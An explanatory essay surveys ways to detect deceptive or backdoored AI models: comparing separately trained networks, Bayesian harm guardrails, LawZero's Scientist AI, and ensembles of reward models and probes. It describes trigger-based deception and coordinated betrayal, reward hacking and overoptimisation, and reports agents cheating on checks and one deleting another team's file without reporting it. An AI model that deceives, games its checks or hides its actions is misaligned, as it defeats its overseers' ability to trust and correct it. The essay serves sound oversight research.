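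A more ambitious proposal is to train one network to recognise its own uncertainty. It would train on prediction tasks in many artificial worlds generated by simple random programs. It would get nothing for asking for help, a small reward for an accurate forecast, and a penalty for giving any outcome much too high a probability. In one version, an accurate forecast earns 0.1, while a forecast of 80% for something with a true chance of 50% loses about 0.44. Kosoy said the details were probably not quite right.

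Hubinger objected that rewarding a behaviour does not guarantee that the network will aim for it. A deceptive network could ask for help whenever appropriate during training and wait for a sign that training was over. The sign might be the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a public challenge in cryptography. Trainers who do not know the factors cannot include them in a test.

Kosoy replied that no such sign would exist if the real world were effectively another draw from the distribution that produced the artificial worlds. Hubinger thought no competitive system could meet this condition, because it would have to read text from the internet and could work out from that text whether training had ended. They agreed that the difficulty lay in the assumption about the real world. By then Hubinger also found the original theorem more promising, because a learner that tracks many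 models and requires the true one to approve gives a guarantee that a single trained network does not.

### A Bayesian oracle that estimates harm

An imitator cannot do much better than the person it copies. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of caution to checking an agent that may be far more capable. Before the agent acts, a *guardrail* estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. When hypotheses disagree, the system blocks the action instead of asking for help.

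They compare the hypotheses, which they call theories, to a committee of wise people whose views fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If most of the others see no danger in a harmful action, a vote would approve it. The committee's highest estimate of the danger, however, is always at least as high as the right member's. When the members' views are not equally plausible, the guardrail has to decide how far to trust the most worried one.

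| | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Theory 2 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| Theory 3 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The ordinary Bayesian forecast for this action is the sum of the products, about 3.7%. Bengio and colleagues instead pick the theory with the largest product, here theory 2, and use its estimate of 30%. If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source and the true theory has a positive prior weight, this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations this takes. If theory 3 is true, 30% is still much too low.

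An agent's actions usually change what it observes next, so its observations are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the imitator's α rule to select the plausible theories, then take the highest estimate of the probability of harm among them. In the table, this estimate is 30% when α is 0.05 and 90% when α is 0.005. With a probability of at least 1 − α/*w*, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. It can be far too high, because a simple theory that wrongly predicts danger everywhere may remain plausible.

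They tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 possible theories of how actions determine rewards. A reward above a certain threshold makes the game explode, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. When α was close to zero, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, and both explosions and rewards were rare. When α was close to one, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more, even though the game was small and the true theory was on the list. Large values of α also usually made the cautious guardrail underestimate the danger of actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion.

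The guardrail also has to distinguish harm from the record of harm. One theory may predict when people are harmed, and another may predict when the town's instruments report harm. While the instruments work, the two theories make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. If an agent tampers with the instruments, the theory about reports gains weight because it predicts the false record correctly. But with a small enough α, both theories will probably be in the plausible set before the first tampering. If the theory about harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the tampering before it happens.

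Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before anyone could use such a guardrail. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly in a realistic setting, and searching for a cautious but plausible theory before every action requires more computation. They suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior and search for the theory. But the bounds don't cover the networks' errors, and an agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit those errors.

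### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop a system of this kind, called Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Scientist AI's core is a Predictor that estimates the probabilities of events without pursuing goals of its own.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio and others at LawZero and several universities, gives a formal safety argument for it. Training should bring the Predictor close to a Bayesian posterior, based on statements that separate a claim from the fact that someone made it. For example, if a company says its product is safe, that is evidence that the company said so, but the Predictor still has to judge from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

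The training also aims to avoid rewarding a prediction for its effects on the world. This addresses Demski's worry about hypotheses that gain influence by causing events they alone predicted. The paper argues that the conditions that make the Predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. The paper's guarantees concern goals that might arise inside the Predictor, and do not prevent someone from making it part of an agent.

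*AI Safety* (2026) describes how a company might use the Predictor. If an AI agent proposed installing a software update, the Predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and a separate program would allow the update only if the risks were below fixed limits. In July, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented LawZero's safety argument as support for using such a watchdog to oversee models already in use. In November, Be Giant reported that Bengio's group was still building the system.

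The Predictor has the main difficulty of the consensus algorithm in a different form. The proofs for the imitator and the guardrail apply to an exact posterior over a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, but the Predictor is a trained approximation. A network could match the posterior closely on almost every question and still be wrong on a few important ones. The Predictor also gives only one answer, so the user cannot see whether a plausible hypothesis disagreed unless the network has been trained to report such disagreement. *AI Safety* recommends supplementing the Predictor with other, partly independent controls.

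A related reservation in *AI and World Models* (2026) is that any proof that a system is safe depends on a model of the world, and Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks both to build that model and to draw conclusions from it. The paper suggests that networks could propose proofs and inferences for ordinary software to check. This could confirm that a conclusion follows from the model, but not that the model is accurate.

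## Comparing separately trained models to find a deceptive one

A developer who cannot compute an exact posterior can train several networks and compare them. This is Demski's consensus algorithm with training runs in place of hypotheses. If one network is deceptive and another is not, they should at some point respond differently to the same input, and a person can investigate before anyone acts on either response.

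Suppose the river town trains five forecasters on the same records, and two of them turn out deceptive. On ordinary days the deceptive two forecast as an honest network would, because otherwise the town would stop using them. So all five agree on those days, as they would if none or all of them were deceptive. The forecasts differ only on a day when the deceptive two stop forecasting as an honest network would.

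Comparison can sometimes expose deception even when no member is honest. If all five models are deceptive but each lies on a different day, the other four give good forecasts that contradict each lie. Comparison fails completely when every member is deceptive and responds to the same cue, such as a sign that training has ended. Such a cue could also set off the coordinated betrayal that Hubinger described.

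### What to vary, what to compare and when to raise the alarm

Changing only the random seed produces different networks with the least computation, especially if all the runs start from one pretrained network and differ only in *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of further training for a particular task. But a fault in the pretrained network or in the data can then affect every run. Giving each run a different part of the data helps if the fault is in only one part. If the saboteur's altered days appear in only one of five sets of records, only one forecaster can learn the backdoor from them, and the other four will give different forecasts when the strange pattern of gauge readings appears.

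A different architecture changes which solutions training favours. A model from another developer may differ in all these ways at once, although developers use similar methods and train on much of the same internet text.

The members also have to work separately, because agents that read one another's work are not independent checks, even if different developers built them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents copy a teammate that cheats to pass an automatic check, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

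If the models are forecasters, the town can compare their probabilities. Agents are harder to compare because two honest agents may write quite different programs for the same job, so an alarm triggered by every difference in wording would go off constantly. The developer can instead compare consequences, such as which files each agent deleted, but someone must decide in advance which ones matter. Asking the models what they did is a poor substitute. The AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

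The developer must also decide how many dissenters should set off the alarm. Suppose ten honest forecasters each make an odd forecast on 1% of days, independently of one another. The alarm goes off on 9.6% of days if one dissenter is enough, and on about 0.01% of days if it takes three. But with a threshold of three, a single honest forecaster that contradicted nine deceptive ones would not set off the alarm, and that is when the town most needs a warning. For the same reason, the person who investigates has to find the right answer rather than side with the majority.

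The town can compare the forecasters before it starts to use them, or every time it needs a forecast. Testing beforehand works only if the tests include the cue. If a deceptive forecaster acts on one input in a million, the town needs about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of including one that makes it act. Comparing the forecasters on every live input avoids this search, because they are compared on the cue itself when it appears, but the town then has to run all five for every forecast.

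### What a given number of runs can establish

If each training run independently has the same probability *p* of producing a deceptive network, the probability that none of *N* networks is deceptive is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For ten networks, this is about 5% when *p* is 26%, and lower when *p* is higher. If none of the ten is deceptive, the *95% upper limit* on *p* is therefore 26%. The limit is 3% for 100 networks and 0.3% for 1,000, or roughly three divided by the number of networks.

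These limits assume that every network is known to be honest. In practice, the town knows only that its checks have not caught any of them. If a check catches a deceptive network 10% of the time, a run has a probability of 0.1 × *p* of producing a network that fails the check. When 100 networks pass, the upper limit of 3% applies to this product, so *p* could be as high as 30%. If the check catches only 1% of deceptive networks, 100 passes are quite likely even if every network is deceptive.

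Comparing the networks does not fill this gap. Even if the town knew that a particular network was honest, and so which side to believe in a disagreement, agreement on ordinary days would not show that the others were honest too.

The probability that a set contains at least one honest network depends on how correlated the runs are. If each of five runs has a 50% chance of being deceptive and the runs are independent, the probability that all five are deceptive is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the probability that at least one is honest is about 97%. If the runs are perfectly correlated, they are either all honest or all deceptive, and the probability is only 50%, the same as for a single run.

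The true correlation may well be between these extremes, because the runs share a training method and nobody knows how often that method produces deceptive networks. Suppose every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A single run is still deceptive with probability 0.5, but each deceptive network is now evidence that the rate is high, which makes the next network more likely to be deceptive too. The correlation between any two runs is one third, and the probability that all *N* are deceptive is 1/(*N* + 1).

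| Probability of at least one honest network | 5 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 97% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Shared but unknown deceptive rate | 83% | 91% | 99% |
| Perfectly correlated runs | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Going from 5 independent runs to 100 cuts the chance of having no honest network from 3% to less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. If the runs have an unknown shared rate, the same increase cuts it only from 17% to 1%. So a developer with a fixed budget may gain more from a second training method than from many more runs of the first, provided the second method does not have the same weakness.

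### How much runs of the same model differ

Nobody can yet count deceptive networks, but researchers have measured how often networks from separate training runs make the same ordinary mistakes. In the classic study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and it is tiny by current standards. All the copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the small final layer that gives the answer.

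On 9,815 ordinary test examples, every copy was right between 83.6% and 84.8% of the time, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 were wrong on the same 526 examples, about a third of a typical copy's mistakes. If the copies had erred independently, the chance of even one such example would have been negligible. McCoy and colleagues point out that some of the 526 were probably mislabeled, so some of these shared mistakes were probably not real.

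The copies then took a test on which a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. It gives the wrong answer for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would score 50%.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare models, because networks that looked alike on ordinary examples had learned different rules, even though they shared a pretrained network and a data set. The 2023 paper *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes later work on the same 100 copies. It reports that copies relying on the shortcut and copies using grammar lay in separate basins, so training had reached two distinct kinds of solution.

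However, the difference became visible only because McCoy and colleagues already suspected the shortcut and wrote sentences to expose it. A vote would not have helped much either, because even the best copy was right only 55% of the time across all the examples where the words overlap and the shortcut fails.

The ordinary disagreements are a problem too, because two copies gave different labels to 6.9% of the ordinary examples. If a deceptive network acts on one input in a million, an alarm that responds to every difference between two such networks will produce about 69,000 false alarms for each real one. The town could reduce this number by ignoring differences that would not change a decision about the flood gates.

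Some differences between training runs are due to chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. But the runs that did best on one set of examples had almost no advantage on another, and the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of examples was only 0.21 points. The runs were about equally good and happened to fail on different examples. The same estimate for the larger model was 2.08 points, so some of its runs really were better than others.

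### What disagreement adds to one model's own doubts

An ensemble's disagreement is useful only if it gives a warning that a single network would not. A common argument for ensembles is that their members agree on familiar inputs, where their shared training data constrain them, and disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with ensembles of image classifiers.

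They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which is zero when the network is certain. With this measure, the uncertainty of an ensemble's average splits exactly into two parts:

ensemble's uncertainty = average uncertainty of its members + disagreement among them

Suppose two networks give an image a 90% and a 50% chance of showing a cat rather than a dog. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble's forecast is 70%, with an uncertainty of 0.42, and the 0.08 above the average is due to disagreement between the networks.

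The ensembles disagreed more on unfamiliar images. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the networks disagreed by nearly the same amount on both. The extra disagreement had come from images on which each network was more uncertain by itself. A single larger network could also match an ensemble's gains in accuracy, and it tended to improve on the same images as the ensemble.

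When conditions are merely unfamiliar, then, a town could get most of the warning from one good forecaster whose predictions include its uncertainty. A deceptive network's predictions need not show any. If it gives rain a 1% chance on a day when an honest network gives 99%, each has an uncertainty of only 0.02, but the disagreement between them is 0.48. The alarm should therefore give extra weight to confident disagreement, which a check of each network's own uncertainty would miss. The experiments with images do not show how often this pattern would appear when one network is deceptive, because nobody trained the classifiers to deceive.

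### Models from different developers

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which may limit how much comparing them helps if runs of one training method share a fault. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

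Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models sharing more of their errors. Some pairs almost always gave the same wrong answer. For example, a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them.

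Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often, even if their mistakes are unrelated. On questions with four options, such models would agree on about 81.3% of answers. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is the excess agreement divided by the largest possible excess:

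(0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.46

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

Even in a large collection, all the models can fail on the same question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 language models in one comparison failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Across these questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer varied fairly evenly from 23%, about the level expected from random choices, to 100%. Where the wrong answers are scattered, comparing the models would still flag the question, although none of them answered it correctly.

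Errors in the answer keys could explain part of these results. When the key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly appear to make the same mistake, and more accurate models do so more often. So agreement on errors probably overstates how similar the best models' real errors are, but I would not expect this to explain rates as high as 60% across tens of models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) makes a similar comparison using forecasts of real events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already settled. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their errors had correlations of 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. If three forecasters have equally large errors with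 this average correlation, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors are uncorrelated.

Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise". On its own, the correlation between their errors is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and pick unrelated numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, on questions where half the answers are yes. Both errors tend to be negative when the answer is yes and positive when it is no, so they have a correlation of 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

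Giving one model several personalities takes fewer resources than using several models, but it may add little. Qian (2026), in *Nous*, built profiles of real traders from their bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, and included these profiles in the instructions to copies of a language model. The copies' forecasts became slightly more varied, but their errors were no less correlated and the group's forecasts were no more accurate. The test had only 28 questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

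All these studies concern questions that models find hard. Models may make the same errors on such questions because they learned from the same text, whereas deception would depend on the goals that training gave them. Highly correlated errors are a reason to doubt that models from different companies are independent, but they do not measure how often the models would be deceptive together.

### Why separate cheating rates are not enough

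Cheating by agents is closer to deception than a wrong quiz answer is, and models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the newest of its 20 models, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

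These differences show that the choice of model matters, but they don't show whether one model would expose another's cheating. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, each cheated in 4.1% of runs. If their cheating were unrelated, both would cheat on the same task about 0.17% of the time. But with the same rates, they could cheat together anywhere from never to 4.1% of the time.

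Suppose each of two models cheats every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others, so both have a cheating rate of 4%. If both cheat in the same scenario, they behave identically and a comparison finds nothing. If they cheat in different scenarios, one model is honest whenever the other cheats, so a comparison shows a difference. Distinguishing these cases requires results for each scenario, because the overall rates are the same.

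Some overlap is unavoidable when cheating rates are high. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, which add up to more than 100%. If they attempted the same set of tasks, both would cheat on at least 13.7% of them and at most 50.9%.

Faisal writes that Gray Swan publishes its data for each model in each of 11 test environments, so researchers could at least check whether two models tend to cheat in the same ones. Small samples would make the answer imprecise, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

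The AI Security Institute's figures have the same limitation. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating rates such as 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A low rate on either test also would not rule out a deceptive model, because a model waiting for a later opportunity would have a reason not to cheat in a test.

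### Training members to disagree

A developer can train separate runs to differ instead of hoping that they will. Suppose that, in the town's records, the harbour flew a warning flag on every day with a downpour. A forecaster could learn to predict rain from the clouds or from the flag, and the developer could not tell from the records which it had learned. The town may also have *unlabelled* inputs, which are descriptions of days without a record of whether it rained. If some of those days had a flag but no clouds, the two rules would give different answers for them.

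Two methods from 2022 use such inputs. In D-BAT, by Matteo Pagliardini and colleagues, a first network trains normally. A second network must also fit the labelled records, but is penalised for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled inputs. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the two would give different answers. If both give rain a 90% chance, this probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network changes its forecast to 10%, the penalty falls to 0.20. The second network can therefore reduce its loss by learning the rule that the first did not use.

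DivDis, by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, trains several output layers on top of one shared network and pushes their answers on unlabelled inputs to be statistically independent. A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the answers differ most, and the developer keeps the layer that does best on them. This resembles Kosoy's suggestion of training a second network to give the opposite answer.

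In principle, this could break the correlation between runs. If an honest rule and a treacherous rule both fit the records, ordinary training may find the treacherous one every time, while a penalty for agreement would push the second network away from it. But the unlabelled inputs must include cases where the two rules differ. If none of the inputs would trigger treacherous behaviour, the second network can avoid the penalty by differing from the first on something harmless.

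The penalty also causes disagreement when nothing is wrong. If the first forecaster is honest and correct, the second can disagree only by being wrong on some unlabelled days. A large network can usually fit the records and still give almost any answer elsewhere, so the existence of a network that disagrees is little evidence of deception. Kosoy's version allows for this by measuring how hard it is to produce such a network.

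Experiments on accuracy give another reason for caution. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2023) reports results from about 600 ensembles, trained with four methods that reward or penalise differences between members. Rewarding differences helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Large networks are usually confident and right on the training examples, so they can differ there only by making some predictions worse. Penalising differences did little harm to ensembles of large networks and sometimes helped them.

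Abe and colleagues also compared more than 1,000 ensembles and found that mixing architectures helped slightly, but much less than using more powerful networks, even though powerful networks differed less from one another. They list D-BAT among the methods that have helped small networks but have not shown a consistent benefit for the larger ones in common use.

A developer who wants accuracy will therefore tend to choose strong members that behave alike, which is the wrong choice for detecting a shared fault. The town could separate the two aims by taking its forecasts from the strongest network and using a more varied set only to raise alarms, though the weaker members would raise more false alarms.

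### A test with planted deception

The studies of BERT, image classifiers and language models measured ordinary errors or cheating. None of them made some models in a set deceptive and then measured whether comparing the models revealed the deception. To test this, one team could train twenty forecasters, using altered records to teach ten of them a backdoor. A second team, which does not know which forecasters have the backdoor or what cue triggers it, would then compare the forecasters and try to find the ones that have it.

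The researchers could then count how many backdoors the team found before those backdoors caused simulated harm, and how many honest forecasters it wrongly accused. They should also give another team only one forecaster at a time, to measure how much the comparison adds. Repeating the test with one cue for all ten backdoors, and again with ten different cues, would show how quickly the method weakens as failures coincide.

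Even a successful test would not show how often ordinary training produces several deceptive networks together, which is the most important number. The researchers would set the correlation themselves by choosing which forecasters to corrupt and whether those forecasters shared a cue. To measure the correlation under ordinary training, they would need a reliable way to recognise deception in a single network, and they would then have much less need to compare networks.

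## Combining several judges of a single model

A developer with only one large model can still check it with several smaller judges. These may be *reward models*, which score the model's answers roughly as a person would, or *probes*, small classifiers applied to the model's internal activity, for example to look for signs of deception.

When the town compares five forecasters, any of the five might be deceptive. Judges of a single model are less likely to be, unless they are large language models. A simple probe is a list of a few thousand numbers, too few to encode a hidden plan, so if two probes disagree, at least one is mistaken rather than deceptive. The danger is that all the judges make the same mistake, as language models from different companies often do, and that the judged model exploits it, which it can do without any intent to deceive. If every reward model overrates long answers,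 training a model to score well with them will produce long answers.

A shared blind spot also limits how much additional judges can help. Suppose each of four probes detects 60% of sabotage. If they miss cases independently, at least one of them detects 97%. But if 30% of sabotage leaves no trace that this kind of probe can detect, the four together detect only 70%, and adding more probes of the same kind will not help.

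### Four rules for the same scores

The town could use four judges to score each action that an AI agent proposes, from 0 (terrible) to 10 (excellent), and allow the action if the combined score is at least 5. Three ways of combining the scores give different decisions:

| Action | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmless | 8, 8, 7, 4 | 6.75 | 4 (blocked) | 5.41 |
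| B, harmless | 10, 6, 5, 5 | 6.50 | 5 | 4.38 (blocked) |
| C, harmful | 9, 8, 8, 1 | 6.50 | 1 (blocked) | 1.38 (blocked) |
| D, harmful | 8, 8, 7, 7 | 7.50 | 7 | 7.38 |

The mean raises no false alarms but allows both harmful actions. For action C, three high scores outweigh the one correct low score. The minimum blocks C, but it also blocks the harmless action A because of a single odd score. The variance penalty blocks C and allows A, but it blocks the harmless action B, because one unusually high score increases the variance just as an unusually low one does.

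A fourth rule is to block an action if any judge raises an alarm. If any score below 5 counts as an alarm, this rule makes the same decisions as taking the minimum score. If only scores below 3 count, the rule blocks C and allows both harmless actions, though the town would have to find the right threshold by testing.

Action D gets through under every rule, because all four judges give it high scores.

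Reward models usually have no upper limit on their scores, which makes the mean riskier. If one reward model gives a bad answer 30 points and three others give it 2 each, the mean is 9 and the median is 2.

### Training against a set of reward models

To train a reward model, developers ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will choose. If one answer scores one point higher than the other, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or 73%.

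Since only the difference between two answers' scores matters, a reward model could add 10 points to every answer to a particular prompt and predict people's choices equally well. Its score would then almost never be the lowest, so it would have almost no influence on the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a small training penalty that keeps the sum of each pair's scores near zero.

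A developer can use the scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning, or can generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score (*best-of-n*). Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Optimising harder for the score selects for more of these errors and eventually leads to *overoptimisation*, a form of reward hacking in which the score keeps rising while the real quality falls.

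Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether a set of five reward models reduces overoptimization. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on these labels, most with 44 million parameters. The five models in each set differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

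For best-of-*n*, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the sets of reward models improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were correct, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In the second case, using the mean still led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, and they prevented it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Preventing it with a single reward model required making that small penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced quality.

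These are good results, but the test was favourable. The gold model both supplied the labels and scored the outcome, so the only errors in the labels were random flips. Human labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier project in which a model trained on 60,000 human comparisons of summaries learned to copy an article's opening sentences. The project's researchers blamed raters who were short of time and preferred copied text because it was an easy sign of accuracy. Every reward model trained on such comparisons is likely to learn the same preference, whatever its random seed.

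### Whether disagreement reveals errors

A set of judges can also show where its scores are unreliable. Gleave and Irving studied this with reward models for summaries, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

They needed to separate two kinds of uncertainty, which Irving explained with a coin in Filan's interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). Before a fair coin is flipped, no practical amount of study will improve on a forecast of 50%. After it has landed under someone's hand, the forecast is still 50%, but looking would settle it. Disagreement among reward models is supposed to measure the second kind, which more data can reduce. If it does, a developer can save money by asking people only about the pairs of answers on which the reward models disagree.

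In Gleave and Irving's experiments, choosing pairs this way worked no better than choosing at random. To find out why, they trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained sets of reward models on labels drawn from those predictions and compared each set's disagreement with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 for sets of three and only 0.36 for a set of 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

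They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. Irving called the paper "a partial negative result" in the interview. He also said that researchers had tried many methods of estimating uncertainty that were more sophisticated than a plain ensemble, and that these often did worse.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues had more success in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). They used an *epistemic neural network*, a network designed to represent its own uncertainty, to choose which answers people should compare, and reached high performance with far fewer comparisons. Uncertainty estimates can therefore be good enough to guide which feedback to collect. Detecting deception is harder, because the estimates must be accurate even on inputs that a model may have chosen because they mislead.

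### Varying the pretraining seed

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

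On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest models agreed with human choices 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks. Reward models that shared a pretraining run were more likely to overrate the same answers.

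The researchers then compared two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. On the Reddit summaries, the answers chosen by the average single reward model beat those of the original model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models from one pretraining run that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and to 90% with five from different pretraining runs. The first ensemble therefore gave less than half the improvement of the second.

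The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, and the cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller reward models on one task. This differs from what Coste and colleagues found with flipped labels, so neither study shows which rule is best in general.

Pretraining several networks takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead tested a single reward model with three separate output layers. This model performed about as well as three full reward models and needed only one pass through the training data rather than three. However, its output layers share everything the rest of the network has learned, including its faults.

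### Errors that every reward model shares

Even the sets from different pretraining runs did not stop reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five cases in which reinforcement learning changed a model's answers dramatically and every member of the set approved:

- Assistants wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
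- These summaries also copied about twice as much text from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers.

The last two changes make sense as ways to avoid errors, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer places for mistakes. On this task, sets of reward models improved little on a single one, and varying the pretraining seed hardly helped. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models led to the same simple strategy.

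They argue that the errors are shared because reward models disagree most about answers near the boundary between good and bad, while training can push a language model far from that boundary. There, the human data contain few examples, and all the reward models extend the same pattern. If slightly longer summaries were slightly better in the data, each reward model may score much longer ones much higher. They warn that other methods, including epistemic neural networks, may have the same weakness.

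The system that measures success can have the same fault. Eisenstein and colleagues first judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same human data. They found more reward hacking when they used a separate language model that had not been trained on those data.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives this pattern a mathematical basis. As more reward models are averaged, a language model trained on the average approaches the one that their long-run average score would produce. That is the model the developer wanted if the reward models' errors cancel out on average, but if the errors share a bias, the language model is fitted to that bias. For example, if every reward model overrates lists by one point and also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of two points, averaging 100 of them reduces that standard deviation to 0.2 points, but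 the average still overrates lists by one point.

### Ensembles of probes

Reward models score the text a model writes, so a well-written lie may score highly with all of them. A probe measures the network's internal activity, which may differ between a lie and an honest statement even if the text shows no sign of the lie.

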